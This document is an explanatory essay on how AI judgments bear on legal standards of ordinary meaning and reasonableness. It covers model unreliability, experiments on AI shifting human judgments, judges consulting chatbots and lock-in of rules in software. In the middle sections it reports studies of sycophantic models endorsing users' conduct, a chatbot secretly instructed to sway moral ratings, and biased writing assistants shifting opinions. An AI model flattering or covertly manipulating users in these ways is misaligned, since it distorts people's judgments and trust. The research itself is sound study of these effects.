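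In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), the law professors Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reply that supporters of the method have left two gaps. The first is reliability, or whether a model gives the same answer when irrelevant details change. The second is epistemic, because even perfectly consistent answers may measure something other than what ordinary people understand.

Grimmelmann and colleagues tested reliability by rerunning published examples, starting with a case that Arbel and David Hoffman had used in earlier work on contracts. Under a prenuptial agreement, the length of the marriage was measured until either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model favored "second" over "first" by more than 100 to 1. When Grimmelmann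 and colleagues gave the same prompt to that model's successor, it favored "first" by more than 2 to 1.

The successor's preference also depended on grammar. When its sentence began with "the" followed directly by the choice of filing, "first" was twice as likely as "second." When the sentence referred to the date of the filing, "second" was five times as likely as "first." Rewriting the problem as a multiple-choice question did not help, because GPT-3.5 chose option A about 91 percent of the time, whichever date was listed there.

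In another example, a judge asked ChatGPT what landscaping means and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, and it answered yes. When Grimmelmann and colleagues asked it the same two questions, it answered no. They traced the difference to chance variations in how the model had defined landscaping in its first answer. The ratio of yes to no answers was 71 percent higher when the definition included a list ending in "or other elements" rather than "or other features".

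A more technical method was no steadier. Arbel and Hoffman compared the numbers models use to represent words, to see whether an insurance policy's reference to floods covered man-made ones. Grimmelmann and colleagues later varied two minor settings in the calculation and got four different results. One supported the court's decision, one contradicted it, one was inconclusive and one failed the method's own quality check.

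These tests used models that are now several generations old, and the problem varied even among those. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in its family, preferred the second filing date whichever option came first. GPT-4 models also seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but their answers changed with the names. Swapping "Jennie" and "Mark" between the two spouses changed the chance that GPT-4 Turbo would immediately commit to the second date from 18 to 49 percent. Better models may well be more consistent, and the near-unanimous answers in the Duke survey suggest that on some questions they already were by 2025.

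The epistemic gap remains even when models are consistent. In the Duke survey, nearly all the models gave answers around 12 months for a ban on working for a competitor, while people's median answer was 6. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren suggest combining several models to reduce error. In the notation used earlier, averaging shrinks e but leaves any b that the models share. An average over all 26 models would therefore still have been near 12 months, and it would have looked more trustworthy than any single answer.

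Supporters sometimes try to close the epistemic gap by pointing to the training data. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky argues that a model that has read almost the whole internet will obviously know how people use words, just as GPS helps with directions. Grimmelmann and colleagues answer that exposure to text proves nothing by itself. They write that playing the whole training collection aloud to a tortoise would not make it an authority on ordinary meaning.

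Comparing models' answers with people's is better evidence than arguing from how models are trained. Arbel's experiments do this, and the results make it hard to claim that models merely repeat legal doctrine or produce arbitrary text. But success on one question does not carry over to the next. Of the models Arbel tested, Mistral Medium came closest to people on negligence and Grok-4-Fast on consent. Asking a model the same question repeatedly also cannot replace asking a varied public. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite the point that a model's scattered answers resemble one person answering many times, not many people answering once. A court that wanted a trustworthy number for a new question would therefore need a new human survey to check the model's answer, and the expense of such surveys was the main reason for turning to models.

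The two sides disagree less about procedure than about theory. Grimmelmann and colleagues object mainly to judges consulting models in chambers. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren note that Grimmelmann and colleagues have no similar objection to litigants offering a model's output as evidence, because it is then tested at trial. Only answers that someone brings to court are tested this way. If a landlord asks a chatbot how much notice to give a tenant and it answers 24 hours, no opponent is there to ask which model gave the answer or what people in that town would have said.

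## How AI judgments change what people think is normal

Experiments give strong evidence that AI immediately changes the answers people give, and weaker evidence that it changes their beliefs for weeks. There is only indirect evidence that it changes norms shared by a whole community. For example, if a chatbot tells a landlord that 24 hours is normal notice, the landlord may give a tenant 24 hours' notice that afternoon, but may not still believe the figure a month later, and other landlords and tenants in the town may never come to expect it.

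### How information about other people affects judgments of negligence

An AI's report of common practice matters little unless people judge conduct partly by what is common. Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, tested how much they do in four experiments. Arbel later repeated the first on AI models. People recruited online acted as jurors, reading a standard jury instruction on negligence and then deciding several short cases. In one, a man suffered burns in a road accident that a transport company could have prevented by buying trucks with reinforced sides. Those trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than the ones the company chose, so they were worth buying only at the lower price.

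In the first experiment, participants found negligence 49 percent of the time when they read that 10 percent of others would have taken the precaution, and 77 percent of the time when they read that 90 percent would have. The price of the precaution made no significant difference. To check whether this was only because the two prices were too close together, Jaeger ran a second experiment with 111 people, in which the precaution cost either nine times the expected loss or one-ninth of it. The price still had no effect, while the information about others raised negligence verdicts from 59 to 77 percent.

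Two smaller experiments, with 60 and 53 people, left out the price and varied the share of others who would have avoided the accident across five levels, from 0 to 90 percent. Ratings of negligence seemed to rise fairly steadily with that share, without an obvious jump once most people took the precaution. The same was true of cases about individuals, including people whose memory had failed or who had reacted too slowly.

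Across the four experiments, participants found negligence in 50.5 percent of cases when the reported share was 10 percent and in 77.3 percent when it was 90 percent. If the relationship is linear, each additional 10 points in the reported share adds about 3 negligence verdicts per 100 cases. A chatbot that overstated a precaution's popularity by 20 points would then add almost 7 verdicts per 100 cases if jurors believed it.

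Jaeger calls reasonableness only a "partly empirical" standard. In the first experiment, 42 percent of participants found negligence even when the defendant had followed common practice and the precaution was not worth its cost. Something other than custom or cost must have influenced them.

The experiments also did not test whether people would believe the percentages, because Jaeger told participants to assume that every fact in the cases was accurate. He notes that jurors in a real trial would be unlikely to receive such a clear percentage. But a chatbot will supply one on request, and people can have good reason to accept it. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models estimate such norms better than individual people do. People can also be badly mistaken about what others think. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language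 Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe research that found 5 to 13 different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their own.

### Answers given soon after an AI judgment

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people that recreated the loop on a small scale. First, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

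The model amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the faces do not reliably predict the answers, a model can improve its predictions by favoring the more common answer. A model trained on nearly error-free answers with the same slight bias did not amplify it, and one trained on random answers with that bias chose "more sad" every time. People's answers about open-textured standards are noisy too, since people disagree about what is reasonable. But a language model is far larger than this image model and learns differently, so the size of the amplification may differ.

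A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. Other groups saw answers from people instead of the model, or saw either kind under a false label. The last two columns of the table show participants' first answers for each set, before they saw another answer.

| Real source of the answers | Source participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
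|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Person | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Person | Person | 11.3% | No significant change over time | No significant change over time |

When participants disagreed with an answer they thought came from AI, they switched to it about a third of the time, regardless of its actual source. They switched much less often when they thought the answer came from a person. Their own first answers also became more biased over time if the other answers came from AI or were labelled as AI, and the change was largest when both were true. These participants were learning a bias as well as deferring to individual answers.

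A second task separated recurring errors from random ones. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, with help from simple algorithms. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. It raised estimates by about 2 points among 120 people who used several algorithms, and by about 5 among 50 people who used only that one. An algorithm whose errors varied at random caused no significant bias. In the notation used earlier, people absorbed part of b, the recurring error, but e, the random error, averaged out. An accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. Participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although both had influenced them equally.

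The experiment that came closest to testing a social norm used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers requested pictures of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants looked at sets of three such pictures for a second and a half each. When asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces, they chose a white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 percent afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. However, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) reports that stereotypes can also reverse when people work with generative AI.

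Researchers have found similar effects on political and social opinions. In an early experiment led by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose AI writing assistant favored one side were twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

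*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) extended the method to 2,582 people and to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who received biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who did not receive them. About three-quarters of those who had AI help considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The suggestions had less effect when participants read them as fixed text, so part of the influence came from seeing them while writing.

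### Advice that takes the user's side

The assistants in these experiments pushed everyone in a group toward the same position, whereas ordinary chatbots often side with whoever is asking about their own behavior. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on whether they behaved badly. The vote had gone against the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's conduct 51 percent of the time on average. The models were responding to a personal problem and had no instruction to predict the vote, but a user could easily take their approval as a sign that other people would approve too. The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the rate may be different for current chatbots.

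Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma like those on the forum and read a reply that either approved of or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that did one or the other. The approving replies made people rate themselves as more in the right, by 1 to 2 points on a seven-point scale. They also made people less willing to apologize or put things right, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Both effects were smallest in the conversations about real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who received approval.

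These figures compare approving replies with critical ones. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that the content of one AI reply can change how people see their own conduct, but not how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would return for advice. Developers who train models on users' ratings could therefore reinforce the models' tendency to approve.

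### Do people discount what they know comes from AI?

Trusting AI less than other people may not protect people from its influence. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from AI, although AI had written every reply. Participants who thought the reply came from AI trusted it less and rated it as lower in quality, but it affected their judgments just as much.

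In Glickman and Sharot's face task, by contrast, the AI label increased the influence on participants. They suggest that participants may have thought AI was better at the task, which seems more plausible for averaging twelve faces than for judging a quarrel between friends. The two results are compatible if a label's effect depends on how competent people think AI is at the specific task. Cheng and colleagues also found that approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. If these perceptions matter, AI may be especially influential on questions about what is normal, because they sound like questions of fact.

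Warnings also failed to reduce the effect in the experiments with biased writing assistants, whether researchers told participants about the bias before or after they wrote.

The reasons that accompany AI advice seem to matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues adapted a classic experiment on group pressure for 165 people in Russia. Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of these, they first heard an answer that went against common moral opinion. Some heard it on a video call from a unanimous group of people who all worked for the researchers. Others heard it from a synthetic voice they believed belonged to an AI system. For some of the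 participants who heard the synthetic voice, it added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimizing harm.

Venerina and colleagues report that the AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the human group did, and that the AI that gave no reasons swayed them clearly less. But their measure makes this result hard to interpret. They scored conformity by how close people's answers were to reference answers, which they say came from a control group that faced no pressure. Closeness to those answers would ordinarily indicate independence, so their conclusion holds only if the reference answers were in fact the ones participants heard from the group or the AI.

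If reasons do make the difference, people are judging AI advice partly on its merits. That gives them limited protection when a chatbot reports a norm, because they can examine an argument about harm but can't easily check a claim that most landlords give 24 hours' notice.

### Do the changes last?

Most of these experiments measured people's opinions within minutes. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the biases they induced would last, and *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), the original report on Jakesch's experiment, calls the change in opinion "likely transient". Public opinion about phone searches also returned to its earlier level within a year of the *Riley* ruling.

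Some evidence suggests that people act on AI advice. *Tailored to you* cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But people can follow advice once without changing their view of what is normal, and they may not report their own behavior accurately.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral opinions. They recruited 53 people (average age 23) through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. If the first rating was above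 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness. A different chatbot discussed the other four acts without raising moral questions. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again about two weeks later.

| Average immorality rating (1–9) | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
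| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the shift was still present two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over that time, but the ratings from the two later dates did not differ significantly. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests they had not noticed its purpose.

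Regression to the mean could also explain the main result. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever happens in between, and the chatbot always argued for a more moderate rating. The neutral conversations cannot rule this out on their own, because ratings there averaged close to the middle of the scale and would not be expected to shift in either direction. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses excluded this explanation. A stronger design would choose at random, for each person, whether the chatbot argued for a higher or lower rating.

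The study also found no consistent change in how severely participants wanted to punish the acts. This is a reason for caution about legal standards, because a juror might take a milder view of some conduct and still award the same damages. The chatbot's replies were also meant to persuade, whereas a chatbot's report of a refund or notice period usually is not. But an ordinary user may see the same figure many times, while participants in Teng's study had at most one conversation about each act. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, the bias grew with repetition.

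Teng and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which the influence of other people faded within about three days. They suggest that AI persuasion may last longer because a chatbot can fit its arguments to the individual. But they did not compare the chatbot with a human persuader, so the difference could come from the method, since talking through an act for several minutes may leave a deeper impression than seeing how a group answered.

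### From individual opinions to a shared norm

A lasting change in many people's opinions produces a shared norm only if those opinions move toward each other. A chatbot that gives every landlord and tenant the same figure of 24 hours could have that effect. But if the chatbot sides with whoever is asking, a landlord and a tenant who each describe their dispute to it may end up further apart than they started. Strong influence on individuals is therefore not in itself evidence of homogenization. Cheng and colleagues could not observe whether the two sides moved apart, because they interviewed only one side of each conflict.

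Researchers have looked most closely for convergence in language, since people leave a large written record of it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews this research, including findings that writing style has become less varied on Reddit, in scientific papers and in peer-reviewed journals. On Reddit, the use of language models is also associated with a loss of the small signs in people's writing that used to reveal their personality or background. College application essays written by models vary less than those written by real applicants, and sound disproportionately like the essays of affluent applicants.

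Much of this evidence concerns text that models produce. If a growing share of Reddit posts are partly AI-written, the posts will become more alike even if the people behind them think as they did before. Sourati and colleagues argue that giving many people the same suggestions also narrows the ideas they have. The experiments with writing assistants make this plausible, but a decline in stylistic variety does not establish it.

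An experiment can at least show that AI causes some of the convergence. In one experiment, summarized in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles and saved Americans more effort than Indians. This is homogenization across communities in the sense defined earlier, although participants wrote the homogenized text with the suggestions in front of them.

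Spontaneous speech is better evidence of a change in people themselves, because nobody drafts it for them. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that words ChatGPT favors became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. Speakers may have picked the words up from chatbots, from AI-written text or from each other. This finding comes closest to showing a change in shared behavior outside the laboratory. Norms about conduct may spread more slowly than vocabulary, or not at all, because a shop loses money when it lengthens its refund period, while a speaker loses nothing by adopting a fashionable word.

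AI can also expose people to a wider variety of views. Sourati and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model can simulate a wider range of perspectives than any one person could offer, and they describe prompting methods that bring out more of that range. Someone who asks a chatbot for the strongest objections to a local custom may encounter views that no neighbor holds. But the same model may offer less variety than a whole population does, so whether AI broadens or narrows opinion depends on what it replaces. It may add to the views of a person who would otherwise have consulted nobody, but reduce the variety in a town whose residents would otherwise have asked many friends.

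A norm can also appear to change when private opinions have not. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes how readers perceive writers and their opinions. If many people use similar assistants for their reviews, complaints and posts, readers could misjudge local opinion. This kind of information about other people changed the verdicts of Jaeger's participants, whether or not anyone had actually taken the precaution.

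To find out whether an AI answer has changed a norm, researchers would need to measure what people do, what they approve of and what they think others do. Kugler and Strahilevitz's repeated surveys on *Riley* offer a partial model. But unlike a court ruling, a chatbot's answer rarely has a single release date, so researchers would also have to compare communities that use AI heavily with similar ones that use it little.

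## How judges and litigants adapt to AI judgments

A judge who follows a chatbot's advice can bind people who never consulted it, while a landlord who does the same affects a few tenants. AI answers can also have an effect without any ruling, because litigants may drop a claim that a model rates as weak or rewrite a contract to match the reading they expect a court to adopt.

### Judges who have asked a chatbot

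The trampoline question that Grimmelmann and colleagues put to ChatGPT came from a real case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline and wanted his insurer to cover a claim over a later injury. The policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define it. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote a separate opinion in the case, which Losey (2024) reprints in *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case*.

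Newsom first checked dictionaries but found no single test for landscaping. Requiring it to be natural would exclude walkways, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement, which Newsom had done at home and considered landscaping. Photographs of Snell's project did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not explain why. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT, which included paths, fences and water features in its definition and answered that installing a trampoline could count. Google's chatbot gave similar answers.

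Snell lost because he had stated on his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. The chatbots' answers did not decide the case, but Newsom published his account to propose that courts consider chatbots alongside dictionaries when they look for ordinary meaning.

Newsom returned to the idea in *United States v. Deleon*, which Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) describes. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the sentence would be longer if the cashier had been "physically restrained". According to The Decoder, Newsom asked GPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase means, and they consistently described force applied through physical contact or a device. That definition seems to exclude the cashier, but the court had to follow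 an earlier decision and upheld the longer sentence. Precedent can therefore stop an AI reading from changing the law, at least where a higher court or earlier panel has settled the question.

Judges disagreed more openly about AI in *Ross v. United States* (2025), a District of Columbia Court of Appeals case. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day, with the windows open a few inches. Firefighters freed the dog before she returned, and an animal control officer said it "looked fine". The trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty without expert testimony or evidence of how hot the car had become. On appeal, the government argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions. Two of the three judges held that common knowledge could not make up for the missing evidence, and they reversed the conviction.

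Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car under those conditions is harmful, and it answered yes without qualification. When he described an older case, in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees, ChatGPT said that the harm depended on several factors. Deahl thought the contrast matched both his common sense and the law.

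The majority replied by asking ChatGPT what a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid would have been worth. It estimated $3,000 to $5,000, which seemed to contradict another earlier case, in which the court had held that jurors could not infer that such a car was worth at least $1,000. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the answer was more cautious. Each side could therefore choose a question whose answer helped its argument.

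Both sides doubted that ChatGPT could measure common knowledge. Deahl pointed out that it had correctly named the forty-first chemical element, which few people could do. He used it for a more limited purpose, reasoning that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true, and much less likely if it is false. The majority worried that a belief can be common and still be wrong. It cited a government web page suggesting that the air under trees can be as much as 25 degrees cooler than the air above nearby blacktop. If courts treated a model's confident answer as proof of common knowledge, prosecutors could rely on facts that jurors had never learned and no witness had explained.

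A third judge, John Howard, joined the majority and praised both colleagues for using AI to examine the problem without delegating the decision. Pruss and Allen argue that the use of language models highlights judges' discretion rather than reducing it, and the exchange in *Ross* fits their view. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests inherently shape the models. Judges can choose how to word a question, but they have no control over how the developer trained the model to answer it.

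### How widely courts and arbitrators use AI

A survey by researchers at Northwestern University and the New York City Bar Association gives a broader picture than published opinions, which come from judges who chose to disclose their use of AI. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that the researchers contacted 502 randomly selected federal judges in late 2025 and 112 replied. More than 60 percent of those who replied had used AI in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent (about 25 judges) used it weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Judges who did not reply may use AI more or less than those who did.

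Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that judges used AI most often for legal research. The cases AI finds can influence a judge's view of what ordinary people consider reasonable, even though the judge did not ask the AI that question. This is especially likely if many judges' tools rank the same decisions first.

Private arbitration has gone further. The American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. If both parties agree to use it, the system evaluates the claims, recommends an outcome and drafts an award (an arbitrator's binding decision). AAA-ICDR says a human arbitrator then revises the draft if necessary and issues it. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards. According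 to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitral institution had previously used AI to generate awards.

This snapshot records how arbitrators have judged builders and their customers, with far less influence from what the public writes online than the snapshot in a general chatbot. It should therefore be better at predicting an arbitrator's decision, but it may be a worse guide to what homeowners now consider a reasonable delay. Aceris Law describes plans to extend the system in 2026 to insurance claims and to disputes between health insurers and medical providers.

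The association expects initial savings of about 20 to 25 percent in time and about 35 percent in cost, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*. The savings depend partly on how arbitrators handle the drafts. An arbitrator who reads every document and reconsiders every finding offers the strongest check on the system but saves the least time.

### How AI advice could make rulings more alike

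If several judges consult the same model, their rulings can become more similar even if none of them follows it completely. Let J be the period a judge would have chosen alone, M the model's answer, and u the judge's uptake, from 0 to 1. The ruling is then

ruling = uM + (1 − u)J.

Suppose three judges would allow two, four and six weeks for a refund. The model's answer is four weeks, and each judge gives it half the weight. Their rulings become three, four and five weeks. The average is still four weeks, but the gap between the strictest and the most generous judge falls from four weeks to two.

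Some of that lost variation may have been unfair, because a buyer's rights should not depend on which judge hears the case. Crootof, whose work on legal lock-in appears below, cites a study in which juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. But differences between judges can also come from local practice or from a judge noticing a change before others do, and the model reduces these differences along with the unfair ones.

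In this example, the same weighting that makes the rulings more alike also slows change. If buyers start to expect two more weeks and all three judges notice, each judge's own view rises by two weeks. But if the model's answer is still four weeks, the rulings rise by only one week.

The size of u for real judges is uncertain. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, people switched to the AI's answer in about a third of disagreements, but they were laypeople making quick visual judgments. Judges have legal training, must usually explain their decisions and may face an appeal. But they also have heavy caseloads, and an AI answer that sounds like evidence could persuade them more than a stranger's opinion would. The Northwestern survey measured how often judges use AI, but not how often it changes a ruling.

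An experiment could measure u directly. Researchers would give many judges the same refund dispute. Some judges would also see an AI answer of four weeks, others would see an AI answer of six weeks, and the rest would see no AI answer. If the six-week group gave longer periods on average than the four-week group, that would show that the AI answer had pulled judges toward it. If rulings varied less within those two groups than within the third, that would show that the AI answer had also made rulings more alike. Repeating the experiment with a fictional survey in place of the AI answer would show whether judges treat a number differently when it comes from AI.

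### How a rule becomes locked into software

Judges can easily stop consulting a chatbot, but a decision process built around software is harder to undo. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, law professor Crootof (2019) explains how such a process could stop the law from changing even with a human judge in charge. By "cyborg justice" she means courts in which people and AI share the work of deciding.

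The process begins when someone turns a legal rule into software and must settle questions the rule left open. Crootof describes an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. They had to decide whether to ticket a driver who was barely over the limit, how much sensor error to allow, and whether a series of violations by one driver counted once or many times. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, compared with 1.5 for programs written to follow its intent. Totals within the first group commonly differed by hundreds. Whichever version a city installed would become its working speed limit, although the law's wording had not changed.

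The software then has to keep up with changes in the community. Human judges do this partly without trying, because they live among other people and new judges replace those who retire. Software needs someone to retrain it, test it and pay for both. Officials may prefer to keep what works, and companies that benefit from the current version may lobby to protect it. Voters are also less likely to demand a change, since a setting in a program attracts less attention than a new statute. Crootof compares the result to a "technological deep state" that resists a new government's policies.

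Human judges can in principle override an outdated result, but Crootof gives several reasons why this would become rare. Judges may trust the system too much, as some pilots have trusted autopilots, and lose skills they no longer practice. They may have to defend rejecting its advice but not accepting it. They may also come to see the system's way of framing a case as the only natural one.

Her most important reason is that designers usually intend overrides for exceptional cases, but a change in social norms makes the software wrong in ordinary ones. For example, a small-claims system might reject any refund request made after four weeks, in a community that has come to accept six. Every buyer who returns a product in the fifth or sixth week would then get an outdated decision. A judge who overrode the system for all of these buyers would be changing the rule, and might reasonably think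 that this is someone else's job.

In Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, the law professor Ryan Calo similarly says that an algorithm could have produced the *Dred Scott* decision, which denied citizenship to Black Americans, but would not have realized decades later that it had been wrong. Human judges made that decision, so his argument is about who corrects mistakes afterwards. Human courts have sometimes taken a very long time to do so.

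Crootof wrote before modern chatbots, which weaken the second step of her argument because developers now replace general-purpose models often, without waiting for a court to ask. This creates almost the opposite problem, since a new model can reverse its predecessor's reading even though neither the contract nor ordinary English has changed, as Grimmelmann and colleagues found with the prenuptial agreement. Lock-in is a more serious risk for specialized systems, which stay the same until their owners pay to update them. Even a frequently updated chatbot can contribute to lock-in if a court copies one of its answers into a form, a guideline or a precedent.

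She also accepts that people may have good reasons to make some rules hard to change. A constitution does this for basic rights, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens. But a constitution states the rules it protects, and people can debate them before adopting it. A company may design software that makes rules hard to change while trying to cut costs, and nobody else may realize there was a choice.

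### What people want from a judge

AI could also change which qualities people look for in a court. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretion and moral judgment in individual cases, from codified justice, which puts standardization first. They predict that AI will both benefit from and encourage a shift toward codified justice.

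They argue that AI can handle many cases quickly and cheaply and at least appears impartial, so courts adopt it first where consistency matters most. As people get used to fast, uniform decisions, human discretion starts to look slow, expensive and biased by comparison. As Crootof summarizes their view, the job of judge may also become less attractive, leaving courts with judges who are less willing to use the discretion they still have.

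The law may eventually change to suit the technology. Suppose AI handles the measurable parts of murder cases accurately, but a murder conviction can also depend on whether the killer had a "malignant heart". A human still has to decide that, so the requirement begins to look like an obstacle. The simplest reform would be to remove it from the definition of murder.

In the refund loop, AI changes the answer to an open-textured question, whereas here people stop asking the question. If a legislature replaced "a reasonable time" with "28 days", the test would become a fixed rule, like a speed limit, and would no longer depend on the community's opinion.

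Early evidence on public attitudes does not show such a shift. Crootof cites a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, who found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. Disclosing the automation or adding human oversight removed this effect. The source of the data mattered far more to people than whether a person or a machine made the decision. The study predates widespread use of chatbots, and Re and Solow-Niederman expect attitudes to change with experience. A better test would survey the same people before and after an AI system handled their own disputes.

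### Claims that never reach court

The common law, which judges develop case by case, can change only if someone brings a case that raises a new question. Most people need a lawyer to do that, and lawyers choose which clients to accept. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (Alexander, 2023) examines what could happen when lawyers use software that predicts who will win to make that choice.

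Such software looks for patterns in past lawsuits. A lawyer enters the facts, the legal claims, the court and the judge, and receives an estimated chance of success. Major legal research companies sell analytics of this kind, and some large law firms have built their own. The data behind these tools are often poor. In one study, the number of opinions a particular federal judge was reported to have issued on a common type of motion in patent cases ranged from nine to thirty-two, depending on the research product. Alexander, however, is mainly concerned with what would happen if the predictions were accurate.

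Her example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, a 2005 California Supreme Court decision. Emily B. had given birth to twins through artificial insemination during her relationship with Elisa B. After they separated, Emily sought child support. The governing statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided a case quite like hers. The court created a new rule that required Elisa to pay, drawing on earlier decisions about men who were not biological fathers, women who were not biological mothers, and a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son.

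Alexander doubts that prediction software would have anticipated the ruling. She thought in 2023 that AI was too weak at reasoning by analogy to connect the earlier cases. Language models have improved greatly since then, and a current one might well construct the winning argument. But it still might not give Emily a high score. Courts usually don't adopt new rules, so a model can explain why a court should adopt one and still predict that it won't.

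A simple calculation shows how the pattern sustains itself. Consider a lawyer who gets paid only if the client wins. Let p be the estimated chance of winning, F the fee and C the cost of bringing the case. The lawyer accepts if

p × F > C.

A lawyer who earns a $60,000 fee only by winning, and who must spend $12,000 on the case, needs a better than 20 percent chance of winning to expect a profit. Suppose that a new kind of claim has a 30 percent chance, but the software estimates 10 percent because nobody has won one before. The expected fee appears to be $6,000, so the lawyer refuses the case. Other lawyers with the same software also refuse, so no court hears the claim and next year's data still contain no wins.

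If the software overrates a bad claim, lawyers take the case and lose, and the loss enters the data and corrects the error. But lawyers turn down claims rated below the threshold, so those estimates are never tested. The software can therefore appear very accurate even if it underrates good claims.

Alexander calls the result legal endogeneity, adapting a term from the sociologist Lauren Edelman. The law's past outputs determine which cases enter the system, so the law stops receiving the unusual cases that would make it change. She compares this to a "super stare decisis". *Stare decisis* is the principle that courts should follow precedent, though a court that follows it can still hear arguments against a precedent.

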